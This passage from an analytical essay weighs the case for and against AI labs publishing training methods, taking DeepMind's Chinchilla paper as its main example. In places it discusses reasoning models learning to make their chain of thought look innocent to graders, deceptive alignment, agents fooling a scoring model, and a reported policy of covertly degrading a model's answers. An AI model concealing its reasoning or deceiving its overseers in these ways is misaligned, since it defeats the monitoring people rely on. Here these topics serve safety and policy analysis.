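In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did a similar calculation. They found the lowest loss a developer could reach with a given compute budget under Kaplan's recipe, then calculated how much compute the Chinchilla recipe would need to match it. By their estimate, the reduction in compute ranged from a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 to a factor of 4 for models on the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. For the largest models of the time, they estimated a factor of 2 to 4.

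In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain from switching recipes as a function of compute, $f(C)$, instead of a single number. A developer using the better recipe needs only $C/f(C)$ to match what the older one achieves with $C$. They found that the gain grows with scale but stays below 10 across much of the range that developers use. In their reconstruction of progress between 2017 and 2023, the switch accounts for a factor of 3.7.

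These figures all assume that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's recipe. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the recipe used for many models isn't public, so the figures aren't evidence of what the Chinchilla paper caused.

The sizes of some well-known models are public, which allows a rough check. The last column below uses the corrected formula to compare each model's training compute with what a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need to reach the same loss.

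| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 2.9 |

These gains are approximate because DeepMind's experiments stopped at 16 billion parameters and the constants in the formula are uncertain. But they suggest that developers were already using more text than Kaplan's recipe called for at these budgets. For a typical large model, a saving by a factor of about two is therefore a better guess than a factor of four.

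It is possible to express such a saving in months. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, a gain of $G$ is worth

$$8.4 \times \log_2 G \text{ months}$$

of ordinary progress in methods. A gain of 2 comes to 8.4 months and a gain of 4 to 16.8. For the four models in the table, the range is about 6 to 13 months.

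If the central estimate of the halving time is correct, this calculation gives an upper bound on how much the paper improved a rival's training efficiency. A rival that already knew the result gained nothing. One that would otherwise have discovered it in December 2022 benefited for only nine months. After that, its methods would have been the same with or without the paper, and any remaining difference would come from what it did in those months, such as releasing a better product and raising more money. The bound excludes the lower cost of running smaller models, which may have mattered more to a company with many customers.

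The exact ratio also soon became less important. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, developers sized their models to minimise training compute until March 2023, when a surge in demand made the cost of running them more important. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss from a fixed training budget, and that many developers now deliberately use far more to get a small model that is cheap to run.

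### The case against publishing it

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Nate Soares, posting as So8res, praised DeepMind for avoiding hype and, he suspected, for keeping some research private, but added that he was "sad to see Chinchilla published". He gave no separate argument about the paper. More broadly, he thought that anyone who insists on doing capabilities research should do it somewhere that can keep it private, because he expected an arms race to kill everyone.

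Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of developers able to build powerful language models, though they don't estimate by how many. Smaller models could be one reason. A 70-billion-parameter model takes a quarter of the memory of a 280-billion-parameter one, so a developer can train and run it on fewer chips. The forum post *Is the scaling race finally on*, which appeared about a week after the paper, added that very large models were harder to engineer and training became less stable at around 100 billion parameters.

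However, the richest developers seem to have benefited most, since the gain was about 1.1 at $10^{21}$ operations and several times larger at Gopher's budget. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about progress in methods generally. A small group also had to find far more text than before. The paper probably did more to speed up laboratories already at or near the frontier than to bring new ones into the race, which is hardly better for someone worried about acceleration.

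The paper may also have attracted investment. *Is the scaling race finally on* argued that it made spending more on large language models much more attractive, since the same budget now bought a better model that was cheaper to run. Some readers expected advanced AI sooner after seeing the results. One reasoned that if large models had trained on too little data for their size, so had human brains, and a much smaller network might match a brain. Another replied that brains may learn more from each example. Even if the first reader was wrong, investors and engineers may have drawn similar conclusions.

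The strongest reason for withholding the Chinchilla paper is that Kaplan's mistake was slowing everyone down. A laboratory that wanted more time for safety research could have gained some simply by letting its competitors keep wasting half their compute. It could still have used the better training method itself, and would then have pulled ahead.

DeepMind would have had difficulty keeping the method secret. It fits into one sentence, so any employee who changed jobs could have passed it on. Publishing Chinchilla's test scores along with its size and the amount of training text would also have revealed the method.

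### The case for publishing it

Publication gave outsiders a much better basis for forecasting AI progress. DeepMind estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would make sense only with about 221 times Gopher's compute and 21 trillion tokens of text, roughly 70 times as many tokens as Gopher had used. Forecasters could see that the supply of good text might become a constraint, and that parameter count was a poor measure of how advanced a model was.

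Some forecasters relied on the formula, including Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. After the correction, Epoch said that many results based on the formula might need revising. The faulty constants had therefore misled some of the people publication was helping. Besiroglu and colleagues could find the mistake only because the paper included enough detail to check it.

The finding that future models would need far more text was also useful to rivals, who could start collecting it. It is hard to say whether forecasters or rivals gained more. Forecasters could have learned most of what mattered from a brief statement of that finding, but any competent rival could have worked out the rest from the same statement.

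DeepMind did withhold the model itself. Chinchilla's model card, a summary of its intended uses and limits, lists DeepMind's own researchers as the model's users and rules out a public release. This was a sensible precaution against misuse, because it kept the model from people who couldn't train one like it themselves. It did very little to prevent acceleration, since a rival laboratory could train its own model from the published recipe.

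In the paper's conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues discuss toxic language, bias and private information in large collections of text. They present their recipe as useful to others, describing their methods as "easy to reproduce in new settings", and don't consider whether it would speed up competitors. They thank Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, for comments on the manuscript, so publishing it was presumably not an oversight by junior staff. Wasil and colleagues report that by early 2023 Hassabis was suggesting the industry might have to stop publishing its findings openly.

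### Had other laboratories already found it?

The evidence that OpenAI knew is indirect. The Decoder reported in 2021 that Sam Altman had told an online meeting that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. He also expected people to be surprised by how much models could improve without growing.

Those remarks fit the Chinchilla recipe well. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and ten times its compute, the rule $C = 6ND$ gives 3 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter. *Is the scaling race finally on* inferred from OpenAI's behaviour that the company had probably noticed its own scaling laws were off, while competitors had spent part of their budgets on oversized models.

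OpenAI could instead have kept its models small to make them cheaper to sell, or planned to spend the extra compute on longer inputs and further training for particular tasks. The report is also second-hand. It relied on notes that an attendee later removed at Altman's request, and another attendee complained that they misrepresented what Altman had said.

Google trained PaLM on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, and Ho and colleagues think it probably did so before anyone had worked out the new scaling laws. Although Google owned DeepMind, the discovery apparently came too late to change this very expensive project. Microsoft and Nvidia had used even fewer tokens per parameter for Megatron-Turing NLG.

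Finding the result took no great insight. DeepMind's team asked the same question as Kaplan's and ran better experiments. The largest budget in the fixed-budget method was $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about half a percent of Gopher's, so several companies could easily have run the same experiments. Yet the mistake in the Kaplan paper went uncorrected in public for about two years, so either hardly anyone checked it or those who did kept quiet.

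Without the Chinchilla paper, other developers would probably have learned before long to train smaller models on more text. ChatGPT created a huge demand for cheap answers, which gave them a strong commercial reason to try it, and they would have noticed how well those models did. If that had happened during 2023, publication brought the discovery forward by perhaps a year or a year and a half for the slowest large developers, and by less for the others.

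For someone who accepts the other premises of the argument for withholding, this makes Chinchilla a better candidate for secrecy than most papers. The paper may well have given several large labs the equivalent of a few months' extra progress in methods. But if OpenAI already had the recipe, secrecy would mainly have held back OpenAI's competitors other than DeepMind.

### The facts that would settle the case

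The most useful evidence would be the training plans that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had in February 2022. If OpenAI was already planning on 15 or 20 tokens per parameter, it learned very little from the paper. If it was planning on two tokens per parameter and changed its plans in April, the paper may have saved it about half the compute for its next large model. Plans from Meta and the smaller developers would show whether the benefit reached beyond the leading companies.

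DeepMind's own records also matter. The model card dates Chinchilla to March 2022, the month the paper appeared, but it doesn't show when the researchers first knew that the old recipe was wrong. If they had known for a year, rivals had also had a year to find the error, and any that hadn't found it might have taken much longer without the paper.

It would be much harder to establish how much investment the paper attracted. ChatGPT came out eight months after the paper, and companies then sharply increased their spending on language models. Even a complete set of planning documents might not show how much of that money they would have spent without the paper.

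## The case for publishing

Outsiders could correct the Chinchilla formula only because DeepMind had published a chart of its training runs. If DeepMind had kept the work private, the mistake would have gone uncorrected. The fourth premise of the argument for withholding is that such losses are smaller than the benefits of withholding.

Some of the losses from withholding research are serious. But people who defend openness often defend all kinds of publication together, and a laboratory could address many of their arguments by publishing its test results and safety concerns while keeping its training methods private.

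### Errors that insiders miss

A laboratory is a poor judge of its own results, especially when it has a financial stake in them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and OpenAI's role became public only on the day the company announced its o3 model's performance. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the one it released. Outsiders who run tests themselves often get much lower scores than the developers report.

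Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes that "safety is error correction" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He argues that medicine and aviation progressed because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. If AI could threaten the whole species, he wants more of the best researchers working to understand it.

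Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness would make the race worse, but explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and the Chinese government to find out what American laboratories are doing anyway. He therefore thinks secrecy would mainly keep out people who could help, leaving a few dozen insiders to decide whether a system more capable than themselves was trustworthy. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to work out whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and Kokotajlo expects similar arguments about AI, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". He guesses that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

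However, none of this requires publishing a training method. Outsiders needed to know who had paid for FrontierMath and to test the model that Meta actually released. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal systems, along with a safety case, which is a written argument that a system won't endanger the public. He would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers use the models under close monitoring. He doesn't want everyone to have the weights, and he thinks safety cases would do little to help China race faster.

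Outsiders sometimes need to know how a laboratory trained a model. Developers read a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If a grading program scores that reasoning during reinforcement learning, the model may learn to make it look innocent whatever the model is really doing. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined OpenAI's analysis of the consequences in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with it. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several Claude models.

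OpenAI revealed a fact about its training that would have been very hard to discover from the finished models, but it did not reveal a recipe that a rival could use. Its staff discussed the details with the reviewers. Redwood Research has invited people at other companies to send it similar documents. Private review is a weaker check than publication, because the reviewers see only what the company shows them, but it lets outsiders examine a method that stays secret.

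Scrutiny of training methods also has a drawback for anyone worried about acceleration, because correcting a method usually makes it work better. DeepMind's paper was an excellent check on Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, and it roughly halved the compute needed for a typical large model.

### Safety research outside the laboratories

People outside the leading laboratories may end up doing most of the important safety research, if only because nobody knows which laboratory will be ahead when it matters most. If these researchers don't know how the leading systems work, they could spend years on the wrong problems. One reader of Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) worried that rules against sharing dangerous ideas leave safety researchers uninformed while capabilities researchers keep talking to one another. The reader cited programs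 like AgentGPT, which used a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. Some people in the field had expected such programs, but many who worried about AI safety seemed surprised. The reader still favored keeping the rules, on balance.

The usual reply is that these researchers need access to models more than they need published methods. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, propose giving outsiders the minimum access their research requires, without releasing the model to everyone. *Model access for third-parties* (2026) lists the current obstacles, none of which a paper about the training method would remove. Developers may never release their best models, or may release them months late. The public versions may refuse requests that the internal ones accept, cost too much, or be impossible to retrain for a particular task.

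A reader of that post distinguished using a model as a research assistant from studying the model itself. Studying a model requires adjusting its parameters and looking at its internal calculations, which a chat window doesn't allow. Companies have offered some of this access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), OpenAI let the public fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning, and Google published the weights of Gemma 3, but not those of its best model. Anthropic gave safety researchers \$1,000 of free use of its models, and sometimes more.

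A recipe for a frontier model would be of little use to a group that couldn't afford to follow it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide" that effectively shuts institutions without specialised hardware out of frontier research, even if they can read the preprints.

The reply is weaker for research into how training shapes a model's behaviour. DeepSeek published the method behind R1, so a university group can apply it to a small model, change the rewards, and see whether the model starts to cheat. Access to a finished model can't replace that experiment, because the researchers need to control the training. This is the best safety argument for publishing methods. It applies mainly to methods that still work at a small scale, and to those that change the goals a model learns or what it learns to conceal. A method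 that only makes training cheaper gives safety researchers much less to study.

### Power in few hands

Konwinski's larger complaint is about who gets to decide. In mid-2026, people criticised Anthropic for a policy that could secretly make its model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. The company reversed the policy. Konwinski objected less to the policy itself than to the fact that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". He compares AI to the early internet, which telecommunications companies had a strong incentive to close. It stayed open because particular people designed protocols that anyone could build on.

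Others fear a coup, which would be worse than an overbearing company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that senior people in an AI project or a government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to seize power. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a secret project to bring in the White House early. If the president already knows about the project and supports it, he will see a whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo also notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress even though the Soviet Union knew about it.

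One reader of Kokotajlo's post doubted that publicity would help. The reader argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent system holds the power, and that if its developers went public, the US government would take over and choose the goals itself. This is a fair objection to relying on publicity alone, but the public has even less chance to object if it knows nothing.

As remedies, Davidson and colleagues propose auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most advanced ones with several parties, and having governments buy from more than one supplier. They don't propose publishing research methods. Similarly, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* calls for much more oversight of the models companies use internally, while still protecting those models from competitors.

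Well-known advocates of open AI are often talking about models rather than methods. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, quoted two of them in its overview of the debate after the White House's 2023 executive order on AI. Yann LeCun thought that a few proprietary systems controlling what everyone reads and sees would be much more dangerous than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones. Andrew Ng accused lobbyists for large companies of exaggerating the danger so that governments would require licences, which would hold back open-source competitors. Both arguments can support releasing weights, but a company can release weights and still say little about how it made them. Stanford HAI found DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, "quite opaque". *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) explains that critics call such selective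 disclosure "open washing" when a company gains a reputation for openness without giving up any power.

Power over AI also depends on chips and money, which a paper doesn't provide. Suppose a frontier training run costs \$2 billion and a published method halves the cost. A company with \$1.2 billion could then afford the run, but a university with \$5 million still couldn't. Publishing the method would have spread power from, say, three rich companies to four.

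Another developer close to the front may be worth having, but it is also what people who favor withholding want to prevent. Publishing a method spreads power and intensifies the race only to the extent that it brings in new competitors, so showing that publication has a large effect doesn't establish that the benefit outweighs the harm. That depends on whether four competing companies are more dangerous than three powerful ones, and reasonable people disagree. Konwinski's proposal avoids part of this conflict. He wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with its own large computers, and he doesn't expect it to match the budgets of the biggest laboratories.

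### If every laboratory published at once

Competitors race harder when they are closely matched because each hopes to get ahead. In the extreme case where every discovery became public immediately, nobody could get ahead. The economist Li Gan (2026) shows in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that publishing would then slow the race.

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capabilities research. Going faster makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe would ruin all of them. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard (roughly, the expected number of catastrophes) by enough. For $N$ competing laboratories, "enough" is

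$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning the market, and $\pi$ is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three laboratories, $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, this comes to $0.75\% + 7.5\%$, or about 8.3% a month.

If all findings are published immediately, no laboratory can gain a head start, so the second term disappears. The first term also shrinks. A laboratory working privately counts only a third of the hazard it adds, because the other two bear the rest. When research is shared, each laboratory's work speeds up all three, so it brings the rewards forward and adds to the danger in the same proportion. This leaves only $r$, or 0.25% a month, the same as under a rule that bound all three laboratories and maximised their joint payoff.

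| Arrangement | Time from automated programming to AI that surpasses human experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, or full and immediate publication | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are scenario assumptions, and Gan set $\kappa$ so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The direction of the effect is more interesting than the numbers. Gan also lists how real publishing falls short of the ideal: papers come out late, which restores part of the head start; laboratories keep some research private; and foreign rivals can read the papers too.

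When everything is published, the laboratories in the model spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capabilities research, because none of them gains an advantage from it. A real company in that position would have a huge incentive to do some research secretly. The result therefore supports requiring every laboratory to publish everything, which would need very intrusive enforcement. It gives little support for one laboratory publishing its research while its rivals withhold theirs.

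Disclosing what AI systems can do, without publishing how they were built, might help laboratories agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting. Firms would have to disclose their systems' capabilities to shorten this delay.

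### Christiano on agents and surprise

Paul Christiano wrote his 2023 post at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tested what language models could do and later became METR. Some people who worried about AI takeover thought even publishing such tests was harmful, because the results might attract investment. Christiano argued for sharing the tests, their results, and descriptions of what models were good and bad at. He also favored sharing small improvements to agent design that were hard to separate from the results.

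An agent, in this sense, is a program that calls a language model many times to complete a long task. It might prompt the model for a plan, then for the first step, then for a check of that step. Christiano thought this was an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, for several reasons. The model proposes steps that a person would approve of, given their understanding of the goal, so a plan people would find unacceptable should be rejected along the way. No one has to reduce the goal to a score that the system could raise without achieving the goal. People can also read the instructions and answers that pass between the parts of the system.

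Christiano's main reason was that a good agent can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, because the surrounding program handles part of the task. He thought the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while hiding other aims, grows with the complexity of the model that developers train as a single unit. Of two equally capable systems, he would therefore have more trust in the one with the smaller model and the better program around it.

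One reader objected that if a second model scores the agent's proposed actions, the agent may learn to fool the scorer. Another expected that once agents became commercially competitive, companies would optimise them further and "burn away" the features that made them safe. Later developments support the second worry. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, learned from rewards for right answers, not from people's approval of each step. A better understanding of agents did not stop developers from using the kind of training that Christiano thought riskier.

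He had a separate argument that would hold even if agents were no safer. In 2023, companies were spending billions on larger models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on agents. That left an overhang of easy improvements, and finding them early would leave fewer to find later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it down by half a day later on, and that a day when AI is very powerful is worth at least two days now, because researchers will have realistic systems to study and governments will be paying attention. If each day lost now returns $\rho$ days later, and each later day is worth $v$ days now, the net gain is

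$$\rho v - 1$$

With Christiano's guesses of 0.5 for $\rho$ and 2 for the value of a later day, the net gain is zero. If governments' attention makes a later day worth 4, the net gain is one day. But Christiano was sympathetic to values of $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9, and at 0.2 a later day would have to be worth more than 5 for there to be any net gain.

This argument is much weaker for most capabilities research. Christiano pointed out that $\rho$ must average zero over all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by one day brings advanced AI one day closer. It is highest in neglected areas, and he thought it mattered more for agents than for making language models more efficient, as the Chinchilla paper did. Agents are no longer neglected either. One reader also noted that the trade works only if the next leap in ability isn't the fatal one, since there would then be no later days to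 gain.

Christiano's argument about surprise has lasted better. A developer that underestimates its model will spend too little on security, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. If its abilities become clear gradually rather than all at once, people have time to debate them, change the rules and find out which precautions fail before a dangerous system is in use. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

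He expected the harm from acceleration to be smaller. The people pushing AI forward fastest already know what their models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Other ideas spread without being published. For example, several people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps, within two months of GPT-3's release. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms.

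The best reply is that a rival can learn even from a measurement that offers no technical help. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that publishes only proof of a danger. Advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival may read the warning as a sign that it is falling behind. After Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

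To illustrate the model, suppose 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are ahead of their rival, and the rival will speed up if it thinks the laboratory is at least 50% likely to be ahead. Warning people is worth 2 to the laboratory, minus a randomly varying burden of reporting. If the rival speeds up, a laboratory that is ahead loses 2 and one that isn't loses 1.

If the rival never sped up in response to warnings, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. Laboratories that are ahead would then send 60% of the warnings, which is enough to make the rival want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, laboratories that are ahead would gain nothing by warning and would stay silent, so the rival would have no reason to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Warning is then worth 1 to laboratories that are ahead and 1.5 to the others, so their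 warning rates are in the ratio two to three, and half the warnings come from each kind.

Publishing warnings can still make everyone safer. Ding proves that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident, even after counting the rival's response. The proof fails when the laboratory has other rewards. In the example, a subsidy that raises the value of a warning from 2 to 3 produces 50% more warnings, but the rival then speeds up after three quarters of them. A company that also gains customers or publicity from a frightening announcement has a similar extra reward, so its willingness to make the announcement is less reassuring.

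### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

Christiano was weighing information about capabilities in general. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a publication will help people who want to misuse AI more than it helps people trying to stop them. This question is narrower, and it also applies to methods. Shevlane and Dafoe break it down as follows.

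| Factor | For potential attackers | For defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Possession without the paper | Would they discover it themselves or get it from one another? | Would they have found the insight, or known about the danger, anyway? |
| Ability to absorb and apply it | Will they read it, does it contain enough to act on, and can they turn defensive knowledge into an attack? | Can they understand it and turn it into protection? |
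| Resources for finding a solution | | How many more people will work on a defence? |
| Existence of a solution | | Can anyone fix the weakness, or detect the attack? |
| Cost of spreading the solution | | Can one organisation apply it, or must millions of people act? |

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range of skill that has been called the "Goldilocks zone". This range differs for each part of a result. A scientific insight helps strong teams that narrowly missed it, while code helps weaker teams.

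Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides took their ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of two master's students who replicated GPT-2 objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before going public.

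Software flaws are an unusually easy case for openness. As Shevlane and Dafoe described it in 2020, a maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret gives only brief protection. AI misuse, by contrast, tends to exploit ordinary human behaviour. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Software that detects fake voices or text might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) takes a similar view of science done by AI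 agents, arguing that unconditional openness "may no longer be viable" for some risks, such as biological ones.

About half of this framework applies to acceleration. The attackers' side applies easily if "attacker" becomes "rival developer". How much a publication speeds up Birch depends on whether Birch would have found Alder's scoring rule anyway, and whether it has the chips and engineers to use it. For a training method, the Goldilocks zone contains the well-funded laboratories that haven't found the method yet.

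Shevlane and Dafoe set aside structural risks, such as military instability, but in an appendix they extend their framework to people who cause harm carelessly. A developer that neglects safety to win fits that description. They suggest fixing the technology itself, possibly before publication. For a training method, this could mean waiting to publish until someone knows how to make the resulting models safe.

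The case for disclosure in computer security depends on defenders being able to use the information, and most efficiency improvements in AI give them nothing useful to do. People affected by a software vulnerability can fix it once they know about it, but knowing how to train models for half the price doesn't help anyone fix the problems caused by a race between AI developers. The closest equivalent to a defender is a safety researcher, who mainly needs time, and publishing the method reduces the time available.

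They also advise researchers to ignore the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what they would want the whole field to do. This is good advice for a conference or professional body, which can influence many laboratories at once. But a laboratory that can't influence the others still has to consider what withholding its own research would achieve.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compares how long withholding a model's weights would delay different groups. In his illustrative baseline, well-resourced adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for the withheld model, and defenders take 1.43. After one year, 61% of these adversaries would have a substitute, but only 50% of defenders would. Releasing the model immediately would therefore expand access more among defenders than among these adversaries. Release could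 still be a mistake, because casual criminals, who have almost no other way to get such a model, would gain the most.

Withholding a method may be less harmful than the same comparison suggests. Rival laboratories will probably find a substitute long before academics do, but they would use the method to train stronger models immediately, while most academics couldn't afford to.

### Which arguments support publishing methods

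One reader of Christiano's post concluded that sharing training techniques for the underlying models is bad, sharing test results is good, and sharing ways to get more out of an existing model is fine. With a few exceptions, the arguments for publishing divide the same way.

| Reason to publish | What outsiders need | Does it require public methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a developer's claims | Test results, funding ties, and models to test | No |
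| Catching dangerous mistakes in training | Details of the training, at least for reviewers | Rarely |
| Studying finished models | Access, including to internal calculations | No |
| Studying how training shapes behaviour | A method that works on small models | Yes |
| Preventing a secret seizure of power | Known capabilities, audits and shared access | No |
| Letting more companies compete | Methods, as well as chips and money | Yes, but it tightens the race |
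| Removing the prize for being first | Every finding from every laboratory, at once | Yes, but only if all take part |
| Avoiding surprise | Measurements and forecasts | No |
| Helping defenders prepare | A description of the danger | Rarely |

The fourth premise is therefore fairly strong for a result like Alder's scoring rule, which makes training cheaper and teaches safety researchers little. It is much weaker for a new way of rewarding models, since outsiders may need to repeat the training to learn what behavior it produces. It fails for a laboratory that also hides what its models can do or what went wrong during training.

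## What laboratories withhold, and whether safety is the reason

A company would keep a method like Alder's scoring rule private whether it feared a dangerous race or only its competitors, so outsiders can't infer its reason from the secrecy alone. The leading laboratories have given both reasons, once in the same sentence. Their emails, policies and conduct suggest that the importance of each reason varies between laboratories and has changed over time.

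### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders were discussing what to keep private before the organisation had a name. In June 2015, Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk that they have an ongoing conversation about which work to release, according to the emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

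OpenAI still promised to collaborate freely when it launched that December. Three weeks later, Musk received an email warning that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the danger worse. The court's copy hides the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) identifies the sender as Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within the hour.

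Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves extremely fast once it passes some threshold. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer, and that it was fine not to share the science. In the meantime, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

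Sutskever's email is the best evidence that safety was once a real reason for secrecy at OpenAI. He was writing privately, before the organisation had a product to protect, and his argument covered methods as well as finished models. The email also shows that OpenAI's openness was partly self-interested. Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent, and OpenAI needed something to offer besides money. It was offering new researchers \$175,000 a year plus a \$125,000 bonus, while one of the people it wanted was earning \$800,000 at Facebook. When OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during its dispute with Musk, it quoted the lines about becoming less open in the main text of its post but replaced the recruitment clause with an ellipsis.

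OpenAI gave a milder account in public. In its 2018 Charter, it said it was publishing most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The Charter does not give competition as a reason to publish less.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for omitting GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI said it would give further technical details to some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

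The day after the launch, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). A month later, an interviewer at Stanford asked him whether the decision was made for safety or because OpenAI needed Microsoft's money. Sutskever (2023) answered, in *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, that capabilities were still too low for safety to be the main reason and that the field was in "the competitive phase". He expected safety to eventually become the main reason. A chief scientist has little to gain by playing down his company's concern for safety, so it is reasonable to believe him about GPT-4.

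The safety argument he gave in 2023 also didn't fit the omissions well. He said that powerful models would eventually make it easy to cause a great deal of harm, which is a reason to keep the weights from the public but a much weaker reason to hide how many parameters the model has. The argument about acceleration would have applied to the model's size and training method, but he didn't make it in either interview.

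Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly. That is hard to reconcile with his January 2016 email, in which he already expected the openness to end. He may have meant that the public commitment was a mistake, or that the change should have come sooner.

Some observers suspected that avoiding copyright lawsuits was another motive. Companies that train on text from the internet risk such lawsuits, and a developer that doesn't describe its data is harder to sue. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI complained that users couldn't tell where the model would fail without knowing what data it was trained on. He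 compared the model to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow.

In early 2025 OpenAI's position seemed to soften. After DeepSeek's success with R1, a Reddit user asked Altman whether the company would consider publishing more of its research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that he favoured the idea and said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. A competitor's success could be a legitimate, if odd, reason to change a safety policy, since withholding a method achieves less once somebody else has published something similar.

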